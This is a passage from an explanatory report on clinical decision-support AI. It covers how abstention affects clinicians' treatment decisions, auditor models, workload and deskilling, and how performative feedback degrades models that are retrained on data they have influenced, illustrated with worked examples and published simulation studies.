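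Abstention still gave the highest treatment accuracy overall. On the other 107 predictions, where the model was usually right, accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for the abstention group. Weighting the two sets by size gives roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. A hospital that tracked only this average would see an improvement and could overlook the additional patients who went without treatment.

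The increase in missed treatments was mostly among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice. Their rate rose from 30% to 43%, compared with 35% to 37% for the 78 who had used one. Jabbour and colleagues call the second group AI-experienced, but the survey question would also cover tools without AI. The comparison is exploratory and has no significance test. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians.

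### Why clinicians missed more treatments

One explanation is that clinicians read the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. The more clinicians trust a system to catch problems, the more reassured they are when it raises no alert. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong positive diagnoses fell from 28% without AI to 21% with abstention, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance. The clinicians had passed a check on whether abstention means that nothing is wrong, but abstention may have been unfamiliar to them. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

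Another explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. If the model shows a high score for heart failure and hides its score for pneumonia, a clinician may treat the heart failure and give too little thought to pneumonia. An experiment that hid all three predictions for some patients would help distinguish the two explanations, because no displayed diagnosis could draw attention away from the others.

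Clinicians also rated the cases slightly harder when the system abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), so some may have hesitated to treat. Tiredness could have contributed too, since everyone judged the patients without AI first.

Written cases can show that an abstention message changes decisions, but not how many real patients would be harmed. The clinicians could not examine anyone, order a test or ask a colleague, and their mistakes affected no patients. The researchers also chose by hand which predictions to hide, so the study didn't test an actual abstention rule.

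The study concerned diagnoses with known answers, but doctors could similarly misread an abstention when choosing between drugs. Suppose the invented hospital's system recommends drug B to common patients and abstains for those with kidney failure. A doctor might take the abstention as a warning against B, when the system only lacks data. Even fewer patients with kidney failure would receive B, so the records would still contain too little data about its effects on them.

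### Auditor models

An auditor model predicts when a first model is likely to be wrong or uncertain, so that the system can hide the first model's predictions in those cases. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested three auditors in a simulation based on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. At triage, the first model predicted death or a move to intensive care, and at discharge it predicted a return within 30 days.

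The simulated clinicians started from the decisions in the records and changed them only when the model predicted a worse outcome. They always accepted such a prediction for patients who were elderly, had a severe complaint, took many medicines or had five or more chronic conditions. For everyone else they accepted it 20% of the time. The table shows the AUC for each arrangement.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some hidden |
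|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89–0.92 |

Hiding the model's predictions helped where clinicians were better than the model and hurt where they were worse. At discharge in Boston, clinicians did best without any model. Clinicians' scores at discharge are surprisingly high for a decision to admit someone or send them home, so those results need confirming.

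The simulation also assumes that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they did in the records, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues' results call into question. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real users might ignore a tool that gives a prediction only some of the time. Users might also learn that the system withholds mistaken predictions and start trusting every prediction it shows. This would worsen their automation bias, which would become dangerous if the auditor went out of date and stopped catching errors.

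### When the system should have abstained but didn't

Clinicians are the last check on a bad recommendation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this check in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a patient monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw advice that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the advice unsafe for two of the six patients.

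Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. They said they would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. If 5% of a system's recommendations were unsafe, physicians stopping 83% and 29% would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, and about 276 of the 950 safe ones.

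In practice, physicians would probably catch unsafe advice less often than they did in the experiment. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues say may have inflated the result, and a third of all the advice was unsafe, which may have kept physicians alert. Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at unsafe advice more than at safe advice. But they did not spend more time on the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor, so the explanations probably did little to help them recognize unsafe advice.

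Hiding all weak advice may not be the right response. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw the system's often poor recommendation did no worse than without advice. They did significantly better than those given a less prescriptive form of advice, who chose an optimal treatment in 43% of decisions. The researchers think the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. This is only tentative evidence that abstaining has a downside.

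With a strong model, AI advice can prevent far more errors than automation bias causes. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes 1,300 assessments of ear images in which clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 right ones to wrong. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original, correct diagnosis, so at most 13 of the new errors could have come from accepting bad advice.

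### Workload

When a system abstains, it leaves people with the hard cases, which take longer, so their work falls by less than their number of cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) designed a system that looks for animals in wildlife photos and passes about 1,000 of 109,000 photos a month to people. They estimate that this would reduce the work from 302 hours to 3. But they calculated the 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every photo, and they estimate that an easy one takes only a second. Allowing one second for each easy photo, the original work is about 33 hours, so the system removes 99% of the photos but only about 90% of the work.

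Deferred cases can also arrive together, because the system may abstain for several patients for the same reason. Suppose a specialist at the invented hospital needs 15 minutes per case and receives 16 cases in an eight-hour day. The cases take four hours in total, so nobody waits if they are evenly spaced. But if the laboratory changes the units of its kidney test and the system abstains for eight patients at once, the last one waits an hour and 45 minutes. No published experiment appears to have tested how clinicians' decisions change during such a surge.

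Some cases will also need a second doctor. In the sepsis simulation, physicians wanted another opinion for 40% of patients before seeing any AI advice.

An AI that sometimes abstains may make confident users more willing to accept the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment with 455 people. The AI either gave advice on all eight decisions or showed "No advice available" for two of them. On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, people who rated their own expertise highly switched to the AI's choice 53% of the time if it had abstained earlier and 38% if it had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

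The researchers link the effect among self-rated experts to lower mental burden. But in cases where the AI abstained for one group, it recommended a different, equally good option to people in the other group who had already chosen well. That second-guessing alone could have made confident people less willing to take its advice.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a system for most patients may get worse at treating those for whom it abstains. The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI. The study was not randomised,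 so a change in patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

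The Polish study is closer to how an abstaining system works, because its endoscopists did some examinations without AI after AI had entered routine use, while the Norwegian study had no AI in its final phase. Neither study covers the harder situation in which a system treats routine patients by itself and clinicians see only the difficult ones. Clinicians would then lose practice with ordinary patients, who show them what a normal response to treatment looks like.

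### How to word an abstention

For a patient with kidney failure, the invented hospital's system could:

- show nothing
- show "No recommendation"
- add the reason: "Only 10 of our 200 past patients with kidney failure received drug B"
- list the data that would resolve the uncertainty

Showing nothing is risky because a doctor can't tell an abstention from a low-risk result or a software failure. Bondi and colleagues made the one direct comparison of silence with a notice, using 198 members of the public and photos on which their model had deferred. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the model had deferred, perhaps because the notice made them concentrate. Adding the model's prediction lowered accuracy. On photos the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 42% of the time, compared with 51% under the other three conditions.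 The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every setting.

The other experiments compared a notice with constant advice, so Jabbour and colleagues can't tell whether showing "the model defers to you" leads to more or fewer missed treatments than showing no message.

Nobody appears to have tested whether giving a reason for abstaining improves clinicians' decisions. The survey by LaRocco and colleagues asked prescribers only what they would prefer to see. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) argues that a reason is useful when a case is ambiguous, since the system can point to the features responsible, but not very informative when the case is unlike the training data. For treatment decisions, knowing that a case is unlike the training data can be useful too. A doctor who learns that only ten such patients received treatment B knows that the problem is a lack of evidence rather than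 evidence of harm.

Few tests have been done of showing clinicians a list of missing data. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, which predicts sepsis and suggests the laboratory tests that would most reduce its uncertainty. Clinicians said they liked it, but the evaluation did not measure the accuracy of their decisions. Such a list would not help with the kidney group, because the missing data are other patients' results. The notice could instead direct the doctor to a kidney specialist or to trials done elsewhere.

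The most promising notice for the hospital is probably a visible one that gives the reason for abstaining and states that the abstention is not evidence against either drug. The hospital would still need to test it with its own doctors, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments even after confirming that they understood a similar point.

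## How recommendations change the data used for retraining

A warning or recommendation changes what clinicians do, and Jabbour and colleagues found that an abstention can too. Researchers call any resulting change in outcomes or data a performative effect. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs an apology instead of describing one. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

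### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use two hospital models to illustrate opposite effects. One model flags a patient who is likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, so staff arrange extra follow-up and the patient stays well. The prediction is self-defeating because it led to effective care that made it look wrong. A model retrained on many such cases learns to rate these patients as low risk, and similar patients may then get no follow-up.

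A mortality model's predictions can be self-fulfilling. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because the model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies. The prediction led to the death if treatment would have saved the patient, but the record looks the same if treatment would have been futile. In both cases, retraining on the record raises the model's predicted risk of death for similar patients.

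A self-defeating warning can also make a dangerous drug look safe. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, imagine a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission and a model that warns doctors about patients who take it. The doctors stop the drug, and fewer of those patients need admission. If the training data list the medicines each patient took at the time of the warning, these patients are still recorded as taking the drug, so the retrained model underestimates its danger.

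### Performative effects and ordinary drift

Data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. The population ages, or a ward adopts a better nursing routine. Such changes are ordinary drift. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, separate the two with a pair of functions:

- *f*ₜ(*x*) is the risk at time *t* for patients with characteristics *x* if no score is in use.
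- *g*ₜ(*x*; *ρ*) is the risk for the same patients if doctors use the score *ρ*.

Drift is a change in *f* over time, while the performative effect is the gap between *f* and *g* at one time. A hospital needs *f* to decide who needs extra care, but once its model is in use, its ordinary records show *g*.

Suppose the complication rate among flagged patients falls from 40% to 20%. If better nursing caused the fall, the model should learn the new figure. If the warnings caused it, a model that learns the new figure will stop giving them, and the risk will return to 40%. The recorded outcomes are the same in both cases. Retraining that ignores the model's own influence treats every change as drift. Liley and colleagues point out that telling the causes apart usually requires measuring patients more often, so that the records show what changed after the score appeared.

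### The retraining recursion

Liley and colleagues work out what happens when a hospital repeatedly fits a new model to its latest records and substitutes it for the old one, which they call naive updating. The first model estimates risk with no model in use. Each later model estimates risk with the previous one in use, so its scores depend on the previous scores:

*ρ*ₙ = *h*(*ρ*ₙ₋₁), where *h*(*z*) = E[*f*(*s*, *g*₁(*z*, *a*), *g*₂(*z*, *u*))].

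Here *z* is the score that doctors see. Each patient has fixed characteristics *s*, such as age; recorded characteristics *a* that care can change, such as current medicines; and unrecorded characteristics *u*. The functions *g*₁ and *g*₂ describe how care changes *a* and *u* in response to the score, *f* gives the risk after those changes, and E averages over the unrecorded characteristics.

Suppose one kind of patient at the invented hospital has a 40% risk of a complication without a model. Doctors give more preventive care when the score is higher. If this care lowers the risk by half the score, then *ρ*ₙ = 0.40 − 0.5*ρ*ₙ₋₁. If it lowers the risk by the whole score, *ρ*ₙ = 0.40 − *ρ*ₙ₋₁.

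| Model version | Care removes half the score | Care removes the whole score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.40 |
| Long run | 0.267 | alternates |

In the middle column, the final model is accurate in the sense that it predicts the 27% complication rate these patients actually have, but their risk without preventive care is still 40%. They would have done better if the hospital had never retrained, because the first model's score of 0.40 would have kept prompting enough care to hold the complication rate at 20%. In the right-hand column, the first model would have prevented every complication, whereas retraining makes the rate alternate between 0% and 40% from one period to the next.

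If version 2 learns from 1,000 of these patients, its estimate of 20% has an interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. This interval is narrow but excludes the true untreated risk, so a system that abstains only when its estimates are imprecise would not abstain here.

Researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast this with a performatively optimal model, which has the smallest prediction error of all possible models when each is judged on the data it produces. Neither property measures patients' health. For example, a model that predicted certain death for patients whose life support then stopped would make no errors. Stability can also waste treatment. In one example by Liley and colleagues, 42.8% of patients had bad outcomes under a stable score, compared with 42.3% under a different score that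 used the same total amount of intervention.

### When the scores converge

Whether scores settle depends on the slope of *h*, which is the change in the next score per small change in the current one. The slopes in the two examples are −0.5 and −1. With a slope of −0.5, each version's score is half as far from the final value as the previous version's, and on the other side of it.

Liley and colleagues prove that there is exactly one score that reproduces itself. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle unless they start there, and end up alternating between two values. They are certain to converge if

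√(*k*₁*k*₃) + √(*k*₂*k*₄) < 1.

In this condition, *k*₁ limits how strongly doctors' interventions respond to the score for recorded characteristics, and *k*₂ does the same for unrecorded ones. *k*₃ and *k*₄ limit how strongly those characteristics affect the risk. The scores are therefore most likely to converge when doctors respond mildly or the intervention has little effect, and more likely to alternate when a treatment is effective and doctors give it readily. They can still converge when the condition isn't met.

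The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each round has new patients of the same kind, and neither the disease nor doctors' response to a given score changes.
- Each model learns only from the latest round, using characteristics measured before doctors acted.
- Each model learns the observed risk exactly.
- A higher score always leads to more intervention, more intervention always lowers the risk, and both relationships are smooth.

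Predictions can still alternate between retrainings when treatment depends on an abrupt cutoff, as it often does in clinical rules. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat everyone, and the second model learns a risk of 10%. Doctors then treat nobody, and the third model learns 40% again.

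Training on all past rounds together would change the pattern. Liley and colleagues list this case as an open problem, but it can be worked out for the simple example. With equal numbers of patients in each round, the hospital whose scores alternated between 0.40 and 0 would instead get 0.40, then 0.20 in every later round. Pooling leaves a steady score at half the untreated risk and removes the alternation, which might have alerted someone.

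The assumption that warnings lower risk can also be wrong. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, a plan for a study of tools that show family doctors which patients are likely to need emergency care, cites earlier findings that emergency admissions in South Wales increased after the tools were introduced. If a warning raised the risk by a quarter of the score, the sequence would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 and settle near 0.53 without alternating.

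### A national score and a misleading comparison

Scotland's emergency admission score, SPARRA, shows how the problem arises in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version, built from the records of about 5.8 million residents. Family doctors could already see scores from the third version, which was in monthly use from 2013 to 2023, and may have acted on them. If this prevented admissions, the fourth version could underestimate the risk of the patients whom the third had helped.

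The developers suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In the simple example, this would keep the score at 0.40, the correct untreated risk. They found that it slightly worsens AUC and calibration. This rule is a cautious stopgap, though, because it would also preserve an old score that had become too high through ordinary drift.

Performative effects can also mislead a hospital about which modelling method is better. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues began with a crude model that gave one risk to patients above a cut-off and another to those below it. Its predictions differed from the true risk by 12.4 percentage points on average. A better type of model was off by only 5.6 points when nobody had intervened, but by 19.7 points when it was fitted after simulated doctors had acted on the crude model's scores. A hospital comparing successive versions would therefore have rejected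 the better method.

### Self-fulfilling prognoses after cardiac arrest

The best evidence on self-fulfilling predictions in real care concerns doctors' forecasts made without AI. Many people remain in a coma after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and most deaths among them follow a decision to limit or stop life support. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre. Of these, 1,431 died after decisions to limit or stop life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, so nobody can know what full treatment would have achieved for them.

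Small groups of experts reviewed each of these 1,431 deaths. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert thought the patient had had a 1% or greater chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. In 227 (16%), all the experts thought so. Only 203 cases had any estimate of 10% or more. These are opinions, and the experts knew that the patients had died. Still, a model that treats every death as proof that the patient's condition was hopeless is probably wrong about some of them.

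Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that such a model largely learns when doctors stopped treatment, rather than which patients could have recovered. Leaving the uncertain patients out of the evaluation hides the problem. In tests on a similar set of 2,497 patients, models with similar AUCs among patients with known outcomes gave quite different probabilities to the uncertain ones. When the team brought its own model closer to the experts' estimates, the model generally became less accurate on the known cases, so the version that experts found less plausible would score better on ordinary accuracy tests.

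Some predictions of a poor outcome are correct without being self-fulfilling. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. Nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Only 33 patients had good outcomes, so the true false-alarm rate could still be around 10%. Even so, the result is good evidence that some combinations of signs predict a poor outcome when treatment continues.

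### How a harmful model can gain accuracy

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its AUC improves. Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the people it helped.

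Some invented numbers show the effect on AUC. Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumour | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because its use has lowered survival in the group that was already less likely to survive. A calibration check would reveal the change, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% of these patients survive. If engineers respond by retraining, the new model will predict 30% and appear perfectly calibrated, so the only warning sign will disappear while the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy.

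Van Amsterdam and colleagues define their terms precisely. Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted chance of the outcome and *λ* a threshold, with treatment for everyone whose prediction exceeds *λ*. The model is self-fulfilling if

AUC after deployment ≥ AUC before deployment,

and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. Their "self-fulfilling" is broader than the everyday term, since a model that improves outcomes can also qualify. What a change in AUC means depends on whom the model selects for treatment and on what happened before:

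| Patients selected for treatment | Previous policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. In every row, the model changes treatment for only one of two groups, so if the AUC rises, either the better-off group improved or the worse-off group declined.

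The last row covers many ordinary warning systems, in which a model loses accuracy when it succeeds in preventing complications. Suppose nobody received preventive treatment before the model was introduced, and half the patients had a 40% risk of complications while the other half had a 10% risk. Treating the high-risk half then cuts their risk to 20%. Complications fall from 25% to 15% of patients, but AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

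The paper's other main result concerns calibration. If a model was calibrated on the historical records, it remains calibrated after deployment only if, for every group,

the treatment did not change, or the treatment has no effect.

In either case, the model did not change anyone's outcome. This applies to a single model that has not been retrained, but a retrained model can be calibrated on its own data and still affect care, as the stable score of 0.267 does.

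### Testing the premises

These results assume one yes-or-no characteristic, a past policy of treating either everyone or nobody, and the same mix of patients before and after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave other cases to future work. In their simulations of this setting, a model could harm patients while its AUC rose, even when treatment effects weren't extreme. The AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some simulations.

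The assumption about past policy matters most for a system that chooses between established treatments. At the invented hospital, doctors gave both drugs to both groups, so a new model could change treatment for everyone at once. Suppose instead that half of the high-risk patients and half of the low-risk patients used to get a preventive treatment, and a new model gives it to every high-risk patient and no low-risk ones. The result depends on which group benefits more from the treatment.

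| | High-risk complications | Low-risk complications | All patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients benefit more | 30% → 20% | 9% → 10% | 19.5% → 15% | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| Low-risk patients benefit more | 39% → 38% | 15% → 20% | 27% → 29% | 0.65 → 0.61 |

AUC falls in both rows, but the model prevents complications in one and causes them in the other. When the past policy was mixed, we can no longer tell from the direction of the change in AUC whether the model helped.

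The calibration result also depends on having only two groups. With more patient characteristics, different kinds of patients can share one predicted risk. Suppose two equally large groups both have a predicted risk of 20%, and a change in treatment lowers the actual risk to 10% in one and raises it to 30% in the other. The observed rate across both groups is still 20%, so the model would be calibrated before and after, although using it had helped one group and harmed the other. Accuracy after deployment is still a poor guide to benefit, but the table for reading AUC applies only to the narrow setting it describes.

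### Whether estimating treatment effects solves the problem

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate the outcome under each treatment, or the difference between treatments. Such models can stop the recursion. In the earlier example, the patients' risk is 40% without preventive treatment and 10% with it. If treated and untreated patients are comparable, a model that estimates the two risks separately produces the same two estimates whether doctors treat a tenth of these patients or nine-tenths, so its advice would not alternate.

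Such models need a different kind of test, because the usual measures barely change when the assumed treatment effect is wrong. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a model that predicts risk with and without statins and a second treatment. Multiplying the assumed effect of either treatment by 0.8 or 1.2 changed the C-index, a measure similar to AUC, by no more than 0.001 among women. This is reassuring about the model's ranking of patients, but it also means a good C-index can't confirm that the assumed treatment effects are correct.

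The remedy also depends on what the records contain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that hospitals may not record the interventions a score prompts. Suppose doctors who follow a recommendation for drug B also check on those patients more often, and the checks cut complications on B from 9% to 7%. If nobody records the checks, the retrained model overestimates the drug's benefit by two percentage points. Liley and colleagues suggest measuring patients again after doctors have acted, or fixing the response in advance with a rule, such as stopping a certain drug when the score exceeds 50%. A fixed rule works only to the extent that doctors follow it.

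The records should also include what the system recommended. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests models that take the earlier prediction as an input, using outcomes simulated from a breast cancer dataset. The models gave some insight into how predictions affected outcomes, but the results depended heavily on the rule that turned predictions into decisions. A more basic problem is that a locked model always gives the same score to patients with the same characteristics, so the records can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the characteristics.

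Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that retraining only on patients who had a score but received no extra treatment is no substitute for a hold-out group, whose members go without the score by design. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 40%, and doctors treat the 80 who look frailest. If 15% of the other 20 have complications, a model trained on those 20 would estimate the untreated risk at 15% for all 100, although that figure comes only from unusually fit patients.

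### How successful advice removes its own evidence

Even complete records can't solve the problem without overlap. In the radiotherapy example, the centre had no untreated patients before the model and no treated patients with fast-growing tumours after it. Comparing the two periods would suggest that radiotherapy helps, but any other change in care or patients from one period to the next would bias the comparison. This assumption about who gets treated makes van Amsterdam and colleagues' table easy to read, but it also removes the data their recommended remedy needs.

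A system's recommendations can destroy the overlap in its initial data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. At the invented hospital, half of common patients used to receive each drug, so the system could compare the two and now recommends B to these patients. The next table shows what it could learn from 9,000 new common patients if the complication rates stayed at 12% on A and 9% on B.

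| Patients who receive B | Patients on A | Interval for B's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| 95% | 450 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| 99% | 90 | −3.7 to 9.7 |
| 100% | 0 | No estimate |

If doctors follow the advice 95% of the time, the interval includes zero. A system that retrained on these records alone, and abstained whenever the interval included zero, would stop recommending B even though B is as good as before. If doctors then went back to their old habits, the new records would again provide enough evidence for the system to recommend B. Keeping the older records would delay this cycle, but only while they still describe current patients and care.

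The few patients who still receive A are also no longer typical. Doctors chose A for them against the system's advice, perhaps because these patients looked too frail for B. If 15% of these 450 patients have complications instead of 12%, B's apparent advantage doubles to 6 percentage points, with an interval of 2.6 to 9.4. The system would then recommend B more confidently than the evidence justifies. Unless the records include the doctors' reasons, a fair comparison requires assigning treatment at random.

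## How much retraining has degraded clinical models

No hospital appears to have published a direct measurement of how much a clinical model degraded after being retrained on data it had influenced. The evidence consists of simulations on real patient records and one simulation based on alerts from a working hospital system. The estimates range from an AUC loss below 2% per retraining to nearly 10% after a single retraining.

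### An early worst case

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, an early simulation study, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict death using 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients died.

The simulation modeled self-fulfilling predictions. If the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the patient received only palliative care, and the recorded outcome changed from survival to death. A wrong prediction of survival did not change the record, because that patient would have died despite treatment. After each batch of patients, the researchers retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to target a 20% false positive rate.

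When clinicians always trusted a simple regression model, its false positive rate on unaltered test patients kept rising over 50 updates, while its AUC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but it predicted death for more and more of those who would survive. In another test, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated each year on clean records, but better than one updated each year on altered records.

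The false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians were sceptical and followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. The researchers also tried lowering clinicians' trust whenever the model's false positive rate rose on the original training data. This helped one type of model but not another, whose threshold rose so much that it appeared to improve on the original data even as it got worse on new patients.

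The assumption of full trust is extreme. Among 1,000 patients with 10% mortality, a false positive rate of 20% means the model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. If all 180 then died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, and a hospital would probably notice long before the fiftieth update. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. It shows that AUC can miss this kind of damage, but it doesn't estimate how much to expect.

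### Retraining after successful warnings

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the opposite case, in which warnings prevent deaths, using data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. Their main variable was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that lead clinicians to prevent the outcome. They split the records into ten periods and retrained the model after each one.

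At the lowest rate above zero, 5%, one retraining cut the mortality model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Because the researchers always set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, the damage appeared as false alarms, which rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors (specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27).

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the final published version, in which the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. These losses are relative, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27, which is 17 percentage points, counts as a 39% loss.

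The loss is surprisingly large for a 5% rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without a model. The model flags 90 of them, and its warnings save four or five. The simulation also assumes that 1% of the unflagged patients who would have survived without the model die because staff pay them less attention. With a specificity of 0.44, that adds about four deaths, almost as many as the warnings prevent. These deaths occur among the patients who looked safest, so they could especially damage the model's accuracy.

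Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at a rate of 5% and 0.41 at 50%. Making the warnings ten times as effective added only 7 points to the 12-point loss, which also suggests that much of the loss at 5% may come from the assumed neglect rather than from successful warnings.

One model can also contaminate the training data of another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of 1,074 deaths in the records used to train a later mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury. If the first model prevented some of these injuries, it also prevented some of the deaths. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the later model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63, and at 50% it was 0.54. A hospital could therefore have this problem even with its first mortality model.

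Models in use at the same time can interfere with each other even without retraining. When a clinician acts on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, so another model's prediction may be out of date. If clinicians acted on 10% of correct predictions, fewer than 1% of all predictions became invalid. If they acted on 75%, between a quarter and a third did. The researchers suggest issuing new predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes.

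### The CHARTwatch study

In October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, an early-warning model that predicts when patients on medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to help decide whether to retrain the model (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). They surveyed clinicians in real time and checked patients' charts to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration. Clinicians said they had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

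The team then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The 10% simulation was closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, they estimated that contamination would change AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the effect would accumulate. For example, if each retraining lowered AUC by 0.01, five would reduce it from 0.80 to 0.75.

This is the best evidence from a hospital so far, but it is limited. The study used real alerts but simulated the retraining. If ten of the 100 alerts prevented deterioration, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 5% to 18%. Reviewers also had to judge what would have happened without each alert, which nobody can observe. The study appears to be available only as a 2025 poster.

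### Why the estimates differ

When warnings prevent bad outcomes, the share of those outcomes missing from the training data is roughly

missing share = *r* × *a* × *e* × *s*.

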